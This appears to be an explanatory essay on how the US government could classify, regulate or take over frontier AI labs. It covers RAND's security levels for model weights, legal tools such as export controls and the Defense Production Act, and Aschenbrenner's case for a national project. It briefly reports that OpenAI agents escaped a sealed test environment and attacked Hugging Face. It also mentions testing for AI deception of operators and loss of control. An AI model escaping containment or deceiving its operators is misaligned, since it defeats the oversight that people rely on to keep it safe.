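# Government classification and control of frontier AI labs: why supporters of securing model weights disagree

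## What it means for a government to classify or control an AI lab

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These private businesses still largely decide for themselves how closely to guard their work, and two groups in the United States want that to change. The China hawks' top priority in AI policy is keeping the US ahead of China. Safety advocates' top priority is preventing catastrophe, whether from misuse, a seizure of power or loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably stop them. Both groups want the government to help keep foreign spies out of the labs, but they disagree about how much further it should go.

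Government involvement in AI labs could range from a warning about a new hacking technique to a single secret programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Much of the argument depends on the meaning of "classification", a narrow term for a legal restriction that makes it an offence to disclose certain information to people without authorization. A government can classify a lab's work without running the lab, or run the lab without owning it.

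### What there is to steal

A lab's main asset is a file containing the model weights, the huge set of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the file can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a May 2024 report by Sella Nevo and five colleagues for the non-profit research organization RAND (2024), explains why this file deserves more protection than anything else a lab has. Rebuilding a frontier model from scratch takes data, methods and a great deal of computing power. The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model takes much less. The thief needs chips and the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and RAND put the cost of running the model below half a cent for roughly 750 words of text.

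A company that catches someone misusing its product can close the account or patch the model, but neither step affects a stolen copy on someone else's machines. The thief can run that copy without the company's filters or monitoring and give it to others. RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly.

Theft would also spare a Chinese lab the step it finds hardest. Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could give him only 16,000, according to leaked remarks in Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, a newsletter issue from July 2026. Stolen weights come already trained. (He would still need chips to run the model for many users at once, so theft does not make the shortage irrelevant.)

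Labs also hold algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that let them train a better model with the same computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure to argue that theft could save a rival years of work. Algorithmic secrets are also harder to protect than weights, because they sit in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. So a lab has to think about its people as well as its servers. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion and planting a spy among the job applicants.

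A developer can copy a model's abilities without a break-in by training its own model on the other model's answers, which is called distillation. In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the US cyber-defence agency CISA warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation, according to Kelley (2026), *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. The agencies attributed large-scale campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok to six China-based firms, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). It is unclear how much the copiers gain. Transformer notes that outsiders don't know how much of the strong Chinese model Kimi K3's ability comes from distillation and how much from its developers' own skill. Securing the weights does little to prevent distillation, because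 the copier only needs to be a customer.

### RAND's five security levels

Most of this debate uses a scale from RAND's 2024 report. The scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attacker it should be able to stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of the attacker | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
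| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals after an easy target | Individual professional hackers, skilled groups making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers and never on laptops, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but resists copying, two independent layers of defence |
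| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | Intelligence agencies that can mount over 100 such operations a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations such a state cares about most | Storage on a completely isolated network, extremely reliable suppliers only, eight layers |

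Nevo and his colleagues built the scale from interviews with 32 experts, including senior staff at frontier labs and government security specialists. The experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people a lab can safely give access to its weights, with some insisting on the low tens. SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses about what would be enough. RAND cautiously describes an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by leading states.

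In 2024 the report described SL5 as "currently not possible" and stated that labs would probably need help from the national security community to implement all of its measures. Advocates of state control often cite this finding, but it is narrower than it sometimes appears. The SL5 benchmark calls for protection equivalent to that of Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information, which US agencies keep in specially approved rooms or buildings called Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs). It sets a level of protection without requiring that the weights be classified, let alone that the government direct the lab. The report left government action outside its scope.

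The scale is also based on the assumption that the thief is foreign. RAND adds that labs will have a significantly harder time securing model weights in countries whose own intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets.

### How secure the labs are now

The public evidence is thin, and some of it comes from the labs. In July 2025, the paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* stated that no company met SL3.

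Anthropic describes its own security, which follows a company standard called ASL-3, a little more favourably. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the list of attackers that ASL-3 covers: activist hackers, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The list looks much like RAND's SL3. But in May 2025 Anthropic removed two kinds of attacker from it, sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state (Anthropic 2026, change log). Protection against insiders is half the definition of SL3, so it is debatable whether ASL-3 meets SL3, though it plainly does not meet SL4.

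Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could stand in for the world's few leading specialists in designing new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following this recommendation alone. It does promise to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and to fund "moonshot" research into unusual ways of stopping the best-resourced attackers. Those projects had started by April 2026.

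Anthropic once promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. It has since retreated from that promise. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company now argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because otherwise it would fall behind and safety would suffer. Whether or not that reasoning is right, if even a lab that advertises its caution will not commit alone to security against attacks by states, somebody else has to require it of every lab, and the government is the obvious candidate.

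The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, sets out requirements for reaching SL5. Its drafters developed them with frontier labs, government partners and security experts, as an addition to an existing US government catalogue of security controls. They concede that some of the requirements differ greatly from current practice.

### Seven degrees of state involvement

A government that wants to do more than watch has many options. They form a rough ladder, from the lightest to the heaviest.

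1. Advice and threat intelligence. Agencies tell labs what attackers are up to, as with the distillation warning, and labs may ignore them. Help can flow the other way too. US intelligence agencies used Anthropic's Mythos model to search sensitive government systems for weaknesses and found some within hours, an official said in Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

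2. Mandatory security standards. A law obliges every frontier lab to reach, say, SL4 by a certain date, and inspectors check. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would begin more gently, with a duty to tell the government what protections are in place, and tighten the rules as models improve. The lab still chooses what to build and whom to hire.

3. Cleared staff and facilities. Some employees go through a government investigation and receive a security clearance, the decision that a person may see classified information. The lab sets aside a SCIF. An intelligence officer can now tell the head of security which foreign unit is inside the network and how the agency knows. Down the corridor, the research remains ordinary commercial work.

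4. Classified research. The government makes some of the lab's own weights, methods or test results secret. A researcher who finds a cheaper way to train a model can no longer publish it, describe it to a colleague without clearance or take it to her next employer. Nor can she show a worrying test result to an outside expert who lacks authorization. The shareholders still own the company.

5. A defence-contractor relationship. The government becomes the dominant customer for the most advanced systems. It pays for them, sets the requirements and decides who else may buy. Boeing is the usual comparison: it may sell stealth fighters only to the government and sells airliners to anyone. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects something of this kind in Situational Awareness' *The Project*.

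6. A merged national project. A national project is a single effort to build advanced AI under government direction, whoever formally owns it. The labs pool their researchers and chips, and the core team moves to a guarded site. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AI as capable as humans, and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, worked out what safeguards one would need, including a board with legal power to refuse the training of a new model.

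7. State ownership. The government takes over the lab itself, which is nationalization in the strict sense. The researchers might then become public employees, with the weights as government property.

The order is only approximate. A strict standard with frequent inspections could constrain a lab more than a loose defence contract would.

### Secrecy, command and property

People often think of classification, control and ownership together because the Manhattan Project combined them. Even there the combination was incomplete, since the government owned the Los Alamos laboratory but the University of California operated it.

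A government can control an AI lab without owning it or classifying its models. In June 2026 the Trump administration, which held no share in Anthropic and had not made its models secret, ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic thought the order unwarranted but complied by switching both models off for all its customers, the Associated Press reported. A bill before Congress, the Frontier Act, would go further and let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

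Private shareholders own defence firms that do highly secret work, so a government can classify a lab's work without owning the lab. State ownership doesn't require secrecy either, since NASA is a state body and publishes much of its research. A government with enough control can have little need for ownership. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the US president might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry towards national defence, to oblige labs to accept contracts and to steer the supply of computing power. Nobody outside the government's project could then train a frontier model, even though the government would not have bought any labs. She adds that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

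The distinction matters because the main objections are to different measures. Secrecy threatens outside scrutiny, the examination of a lab's models and conduct by people who answer to neither the lab nor its government sponsor. Unified command raises the fear of concentration of power, the gathering of decisive economic, political or military capability in very few hands. A change of ownership alone contributes comparatively little to either problem. So "nationalize the labs" is a poor summary of most proposals in this debate, including several that critics describe that way.

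### Where hawks and safety advocates part

On the lower rungs, the two camps want much the same things. Hawks fear losing the American lead, which The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* put at only seven to ten months after DeepSeek's success. Safety advocates fear a dangerous model running with no safeguards and nobody able to withdraw it. Both can support the call by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) for higher security requirements at labs and data centres. Both can also agree with *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) that securing the labs is a national security responsibility too important to leave as a private business decision. Either camp can accept cleared staff and a few SCIFs. They divide at the fourth rung, classified research. Hawks consider secrecy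 about methods and results reasonable if it keeps the lead, while many safety advocates think it would hide the information outsiders might use to recognise a dangerous model. Above that rung, safety advocates also disagree with one another, because a merged project could end the race between American labs but could also leave one group of officials with nobody to check them.

Some people worry about both competition with China and AI safety. Aschenbrenner wants the US to beat China and also thinks competing startups cannot be trusted to control superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans). Transformer argues for tighter chip export controls on the grounds that better Chinese models would endanger the United States and that Chinese developers have much worse safety practices.

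## The legal powers Washington could use

American law already gives the government several ways to restrict or direct a lab's work. Congress and earlier presidents designed nearly all of these powers for other things, such as warplanes, nuclear weapons and wartime shortages, and the powers fit a privately trained model badly. The government has considerable power over a lab that takes its contracts or sends technology abroad, but much less over one that does neither.

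### When the government can classify private work

Most classification rests on Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. An official may classify information under the order only if four conditions all hold:

- The official has the authority to classify.
- The government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or has it under its control.
- The information falls into one of the order's listed categories.
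- The official determines that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security.

A frontier model could meet most of these requirements. The categories include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and a model that can break into power grids would plausibly satisfy the test of harm. The obstacle is the requirement that the government have a stake in the information. A company that trains a model with its own money, on chips it owns or rents, has made something that the government neither owns nor ordered. The government wouldn't "control" the model either, because in classification rules that word means an agency's authority to regulate access to information that the agency originated, so a general power to regulate the AI industry would not count.

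A contract can give the government the power to classify a lab's model weights. Suppose the Pentagon pays a lab to train a version of its model that finds flaws in foreign military networks. The contract includes a security specification that lists which parts of the work are classified and at what level. The lab obtains a clearance for its premises, shows that foreign owners cannot steer its decisions, and assigns cleared employees to the work. Because the lab produces that version's weights for the government, the government can classify them, even if the contract leaves the company with commercial rights. The government can also classify test results and any new training method the lab invents during the work.

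The commercial model that the lab started from stays outside these restrictions, since the lab made it for customers in general. But if a researcher on the Pentagon job discovers a cheaper way to train models, the lab may need official permission to use it in its next public release. More and more of a lab's ordinary research could become restricted this way without anyone deciding to classify the company.

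Selling the government a subscription to a model does not give it the power to classify that model. Officials could classify the list of weaknesses that Anthropic's Mythos model found in sensitive government systems, because both the systems and the search belonged to the government, but that would not give them the right to classify Mythos itself.

A president could rewrite the order without Congress's approval. But the order applies to the executive branch and to people who have accepted its terms through a government job, a clearance or a contract, so a new definition wouldn't by itself bind an unwilling lab. Criminal penalties come from statutes. The broadest is the Espionage Act of 1917, which covers information "relating to the national defense" and does not mention ownership. But courts have generally read it to protect information that the government itself holds closely, and prosecuting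 a company under it for disclosing its own research would be new.

### Nuclear secrets and secret patents

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, applies to information no matter who owns it. It restricts all data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, and about the production of the special nuclear material that goes into them, unless the government has released the data. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment it is created, without an official having to classify it. A physicist who works out a bomb design on her own creates restricted data when she writes it down.

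The best-known test of the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rules was *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used unclassified sources and interviews. The government sued, and Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, issued a preliminary injunction against publication that lasted about six months, partly because Congress had expressly authorized injunctions in the Act. Others published similar material before the appeals court could rule, so the government dropped the case and the magazine printed the article. No higher court has decided whether Congress can make a private person's own ideas secret from the moment they are created, so supporters of a similar rule for AI can cite only one trial judge's preliminary ruling.

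They would also need a new statute, since nothing in the Atomic Energy Act covers model weights. The Act might cover warhead designs that a model produced, but not the model's skill at writing code or breaking into networks. Drafting the new statute would be harder than drafting the Atomic Energy Act was in 1946, when most of the people who knew how to build a bomb had worked on the government's own project. Knowledge of AI is scattered across companies, universities and countries, and the same training improvement serves both a homework assistant and a cyberweapon.

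Congress would have to choose what to make secret. A threshold based on computing power is easy to measure, but training methods keep getting more efficient, so a fixed number would soon miss dangerous models. A threshold based on capability follows the danger more closely, but no one would know whether the law applied to a model until it was tested, and by then the researchers would have been discussing it freely.

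The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to private work, but only through the patent office. When an inventor files an application, the office can show it to defence agencies. If an agency head concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the patent commissioner orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order normally lasts a year, and the commissioner can renew it. An inventor who violates an order risks up to two years in prison. Inventors can claim compensation for losses an order causes. Several thousand orders are in force at any time.

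A lab can avoid the Invention Secrecy Act by not filing for patents. Labs mostly protect their algorithmic secrets by not disclosing them, and they don't need patents on model weights. The Act could apply to a lab that tried to patent a new chip design or training technique, but it gives the government no access to a lab's unfiled research.

### Export controls on weights

Export law is a more practical option, because it applies to privately owned technology and regulates only where that technology goes. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends a controlled item abroad. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

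In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, Commerce used this power on model weights for the first time. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion controlled the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, unless the developer had published them. Companies would have needed a licence to send controlled weights to most of the world, with exceptions for trusted firms from allied countries. On May 13, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Critics had objected mostly to the rule's limits on chip sales, which sorted countries into tiers, so its withdrawal is weak evidence about whether a control on weights alone would survive.

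Commerce can require a licence for a particular product by writing to a single company, without issuing a general rule, as it did with Nvidia's most advanced chips in August 2022. Even within the United States, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, unless the person is a permanent resident or has refugee protection. At a lab with many foreign researchers, such a letter could remove half a team from the work. The June 2026 order to Anthropic showed that a restriction on foreign nationals can end up cutting off access for everyone.

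Export controls still leave the lab free to train what it likes, run the model in the United States and sell access to Americans. They do not require it to hand anything to the government. The regulations also generally don't cover unclassified technology that its owner has published, so a lab that posted its weights for anyone to download would put them outside the ordinary controls.

### The Defense Production Act, title by title

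The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950, early in the Korean War, is the closest thing the president has to a general power to direct a company. It used to be much stronger. The Act originally had seven titles. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress renewed only Titles I, III and VII in 1953 and let the others expire, including Title II, which had allowed the government to requisition property.

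Title I lets the president require a business to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other customers. He has broad discretion to use this power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), he may act when he "deems" it necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence. The Research Service also describes a general condition on Title I, that the president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. But the statute ties this finding to controlling the general distribution of a material in the marketplace, so a single order to a single lab might not need it.

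An order for a service that the lab already sells would be on fairly firm ground. The government could require a lab to give the Pentagon computing time on its newest model before serving its commercial customers. An order to hand over the weights is more doubtful. The regulations let a supplier reject an order for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform, and a lab that has only ever sold access could argue that the weights are no more for sale than its head office. The government could answer that it wants a product the lab plainly makes, delivered in a different way. No court has settled the point. (The Pentagon has already threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, in a dispute over military use.)

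Title I also excludes contracts of employment, so the president can require a lab to fill the government's orders first but can't compel its researchers to stay and build the product.

Title III lets the government use loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to expand production that national defence requires. The government could help pay for a secure data centre or buy the first batch of tamper-resistant servers, and attach security conditions, though a lab that dislikes the conditions can turn the money down.

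Title VII contains definitions and smaller powers, including the authority to gather information. President Biden used that authority in an October 2023 order requiring AI developers to report on their largest training runs, including who held the weights and how they protected them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A successor could issue a similar one, which would let the government learn what a lab had but not control what the lab did next.

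Title VII of the Defense Production Act also allows voluntary agreements, in which competing companies plan together for national defence with some protection from antitrust law. Trump invoked that provision in June 2026 to tackle bottlenecks in weapons production, CBS News reported in *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Labs could use such an agreement to share details of attacks and agree on common security standards. Title VII also provides for a reserve of industry executives to serve in government in an emergency, but service is voluntary.

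Most of the Act is temporary, and as of December 2026 it is close to expiring. It was due to expire on September 30, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft for the stopgap spending law, moved the date to December 11. Trump signed that law on September 2, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). On October 22 he invoked Title III for oil production and refining, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. In early December Congress had not yet agreed on what would follow the stopgap, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*.

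A lapse in the Defense Production Act would matter less than it sounds. The Act also lapsed for ten months in 1990 and 1991, and again in October 2025, and Congress revived it both times. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, but *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, a note on the 2025 gap by the law firm Haynes Boone, argues that they can probably keep placing orders under some existing ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the provision for voluntary agreements among the sections that do not expire.

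A pending House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 2031 and narrow Title I. The president could use Title I only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026. The new limit may not restrain a determined president much, because presidents can declare national emergencies on their own authority and have often done so.

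### Seizure, compensation and free speech

The Supreme Court's 1952 decision in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* bears on whether a president could seize an AI lab by executive order. In April of that year, Harry Truman expected a strike to halt steel production during the Korean War and ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. Eight weeks later the Court ruled against him, six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither provided it. Justice Robert Jackson argued that presidential power is weakest when the president acts against the will of Congress, and later courts have relied more heavily on his opinion than on Black's.

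Truman's lawyers conceded that he had not met the conditions of the two statutes that allowed some seizures. One was the requisition title of the Defense Production Act, which no longer exists. The other, which survives in the Military Selective Service Act, lets the president take over a plant whose owner fails to fill a compulsory order for articles that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces. Congress had factories in mind, and the government would have to persuade a court that a general-purpose model is such an article. A president who seized a lab today would therefore be in about as weak a legal position as Truman. He would have some hope, because the Court has at other times treated long congressional tolerance of a practice as a form of consent, notably in the Iranian assets case *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981).

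Timing helps the government more than any precedent does. When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, the Supreme Court ruled against him about eight weeks later, and the companies got their mills back. If officials copied a lab's weights on the first day of a seizure, a court could order them to delete the file eight weeks later, but they would still know what they had learned from it.

Even when a seizure is lawful, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property, and weights and algorithmic secrets look like strong candidates. The compensation requirement wouldn't prevent a seizure, but a frontier lab would cost so much that a president would almost certainly need Congress to provide the money.

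Secrecy orders raise a different problem, because the First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to stop a publication in advance. In the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court refused to block newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. A research paper about a training method is plainly speech, but weights are a harder case. Federal appeals courts treated source code as protected speech in the encryption disputes of the 1990s, partly because programmers read it and use it to exchange ideas. Nobody reads a file of billions of numbers, so a court might regard weights as closer to a machine than to an essay. An employee who has signed a government secrecy agreement has much less protection, since the Supreme Court enforced one against a former CIA officer in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). A lab's ordinary confidentiality agreement, by contrast, is a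 promise to the company, which can waive it.

### What the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would add

Congress could fill many of these gaps, and some members have proposed to. The Frontier Act includes a power to suspend dangerous models. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which goes further than the Frontier Act in collecting the labs' technology.

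The bill would apply to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the level the withdrawn export rule used. Within 90 days the Department of Energy, which already guards the country's nuclear secrets, would set up a programme to test these systems for loss of control, deception of their operators and usefulness to foreign adversaries. Developers would have to take part and hand over materials the department needed for the tests, possibly including code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The testing would be classified, as would the independent assessments, which the department would arrange "to the extent feasible".

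Press coverage has concentrated on one clause, which Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* called perhaps the bill's most controversial. The clause would require the department to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise. The department would gain no power to take over a lab, and Congress would have to pass another law before anyone could do so. Hawley and Blumenthal defend planning for extreme scenarios as a strength of the bill.

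The duty to hand over weights would change more in practice. It would give the government copies of the most valuable files in the industry, and the bill sets no security standard for storing them. A lab might also claim compensation. In *Monsanto*, the Court found no taking where a pesticide maker had submitted its data knowing that the government might disclose it, because the company got permission to sell a dangerous product in return. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat selling raisins as a special benefit of that kind. A lab's claim could depend on whether judges consider permission to sell a frontier model a special benefit.

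MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post on the site of a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, called the bill "an exciting step", though the author was giving a personal view. As of June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a bill-tracking page, listed no action since the bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Pending bills die when a Congress ends, and the next one convenes on January 3, 2027, as Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes. Unless the bill passes in the last weeks of the session, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

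### A dangerous model with no government contract

Suppose a San Francisco lab finishes a model that can find unknown flaws in power station software and write working attacks that exploit them. The lab has no government contract, and a fifth of the team are foreign nationals on work visas. It published one paper on the training method last year and has a second ready to post. The White House hears about the model and wants to restrict access to it.

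Washington can't classify a frontier lab's model weights under Executive Order 13526, because the lab didn't produce them for the government. The Atomic Energy Act doesn't apply, and there is no patent application to make secret. The quickest tool is a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before the weights leave the country or reach a foreign national. While the Defense Production Act remains in force, the president can also demand information about the model and its protections, and place a priority order for access so that government teams can use it to find flaws in American power stations. He could also try to order a copy of the weights, but the lab could refuse and go to court. None of these powers clearly stops the lab from selling the model to American customers. An allocation order under the Defense Production Act might, if the president found the model scarce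 and critical, but the Act exists to get goods to the military, and using it to keep a product off the market would invite a legal challenge.

The government has less power over the staff. It cannot make them apply for clearances or prevent them from resigning. The American researchers have no duty of secrecy to the government, although the export rules forbid them to share controlled technology privately with foreigners. The letter would affect visa holders immediately, because the lab would have to keep them away from the controlled technology until it obtained licences for them, even if they had invented it.

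The government cannot recall last year's paper. To stop the new one, it would need an injunction, but it would lack the express authority to seek one that Congress had provided in the *Progressive* case. It would probably lose unless the paper amounted to instructions for a specific attack. Officials could ask the lab to withhold the paper, and a responsible lab might well agree.

The White House would do better to offer a contract. If the lab agrees to build a version of its model for defending the power grid, the government can classify that version, clear the people who work on it and review what they publish about it. It can also negotiate terms that it could not have imposed on the original model, such as stronger security and a delay before release. The lab's consent might not be entirely free, because the government could hold up its export licences and its employees' access to their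 own work.

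## The hawks' case for a national project

Under current law, the US government can restrict a lab's exports, require it to fill government orders first, and classify work the government has paid for. Some China hawks think these powers are far too weak for the technology they expect, and want the government to take charge of building superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired a few months earlier, made the best-known case for this in *The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. A congressional advisory commission proposed something similar in November 2024, and in April 2025 Gladstone AI, a small firm, set out how such a project might run.

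### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner begins with the military argument that superintelligence will probably make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months could decide a conflict. A country with superintelligence might hack far better than any human team, or send swarms of stealthy drones to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before they could launch. The United States would need superintelligence first of all to defend itself against such attacks. Building it would therefore be the country's most important defence project, whether the government or a private company employed the engineers.

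The rest of the chapter depends on this premise. If AI turns out to be extremely useful but not decisive, the armed forces have good reason to buy a lot of it and much less reason to run the labs.

He then argues that a startup cannot keep such a technology from China. If the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, made stealing the weights its top priority, a lab would need extreme vetting of its staff, constant monitoring, a SCIF (a secure facility for classified work), limits on researchers' freedom to leave and physical protection for its data centres. Aschenbrenner thinks only the government can provide some of these measures. He considers security alone enough to justify a government project, because the US has no lead if China can copy its work. But a lab could adopt many of these measures through mandatory standards and cleared staff, without merging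 with its rivals. Government control also doesn't guarantee security, since Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project.

His next argument is about who gives the orders. A chief executive whose company built superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and wouldn't even need the staff to cooperate, because AI would have replaced most of them. Democracies decided long ago that elected governments should control the armed forces. Courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained those governments for centuries, whereas the labs' special governance arrangements "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI, whose non-profit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days. Aschenbrenner adds that nobody keeps the government's nuclear weapons in check by giving private companies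 their own. (If AI can replace a company's staff, it can also replace the officers who might refuse an illegal order, so the older safeguards might not survive either.)

Aschenbrenner also argues from safety, which goes beyond the usual hawkish case. He expects an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems and progress becomes extremely fast. During that period the people in charge might see ambiguous signs that the next model would be hard to control, and want three months to investigate. In a hypothetical race, three American labs are a month apart and the nearest Chinese lab is nine months behind. If the leading lab pauses alone for three months, both American rivals overtake it. A merged American project could pause for the same three months and still be six months ahead of China. Aschenbrenner calls this spending some of the lead.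 It works only if China hasn't stolen the weights, which is why he cares so much about security.

Regulation could in principle impose the same pause on all three labs, but he thinks it would be too slow when the situation changes every week. He compares the decisions involved to wartime decisions. He isn't confident that a government project would handle them competently, but he thinks the private alternative is worse.

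Finally, he wants a project that could manage relations with the rest of the world. Close allies would pool their resources, as Britain and the United States did in the Quebec Agreement of 1943, a secret pact on the atomic bomb. Other countries, including some that aren't democracies, would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted safety rules. The United States would enforce the arrangement if necessary.

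### Prediction and advocacy

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". He thinks a government project will happen whether or not anyone likes it. He compares this to the spring of 2020, when American officials went from dismissing Covid to shutting down the country within weeks, and Congress found trillions of dollars. He expects enormous AI revenues, some frightening demonstrations and perhaps the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs to change minds just as abruptly. He predicts that a few hundred researchers will have moved to a secure site by some point between late 2026 and 2028.

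This forecast needs different evidence from his claim that a project would be good. Washington could take over the labs and do it terribly, as he acknowledges, or it could never adopt a project that would have been good. His advice combines the two claims. He argues that since a project is coming anyway, the government should start early, while there is time to tighten security and choose competent leaders. Someone who thinks the government might stay out has no reason to accept that advice, and may prefer to use the time to argue against a project.

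His forecast has had mixed results so far. There have been frightening demonstrations, such as in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yet the labs remain separate private companies. The forecast runs until 2028, so it is too early to call him wrong, but he expected shocks of this kind to bring the government in quickly.

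He thinks the government is more likely to use the labs as contractors, as it does Boeing, than to nationalize them outright, though he considers nationalization possible. The labs, the big cloud computing companies and the government might form a joint venture, with the labs agreeing "voluntarily" to merge (the quotation marks are his). He notes that this would be far more private than nuclear weapons production, where contractors make components but may never possess a finished bomb. Congress would have to provide the money, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials. Once the most dangerous period had passed, companies would go back to developing civilian uses on their own.

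Under Aschenbrenner's plan, the labs' shareholders might well keep their shares, but they and their executives would lose the power to decide what to build, who could use it and when to pause.

### What the Commission asked for

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, published on November 19, 2024, made 32 recommendations. The government technology site MeriTalk reported that the first was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI at least as capable as humans at nearly any mental task.

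*Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems* (Rinko, 2024) describes two practical steps that the Commission attached to its proposal. Congress would give the executive branch money and multiyear contracting authority to support leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority under the Defense Production Act's ordering system.

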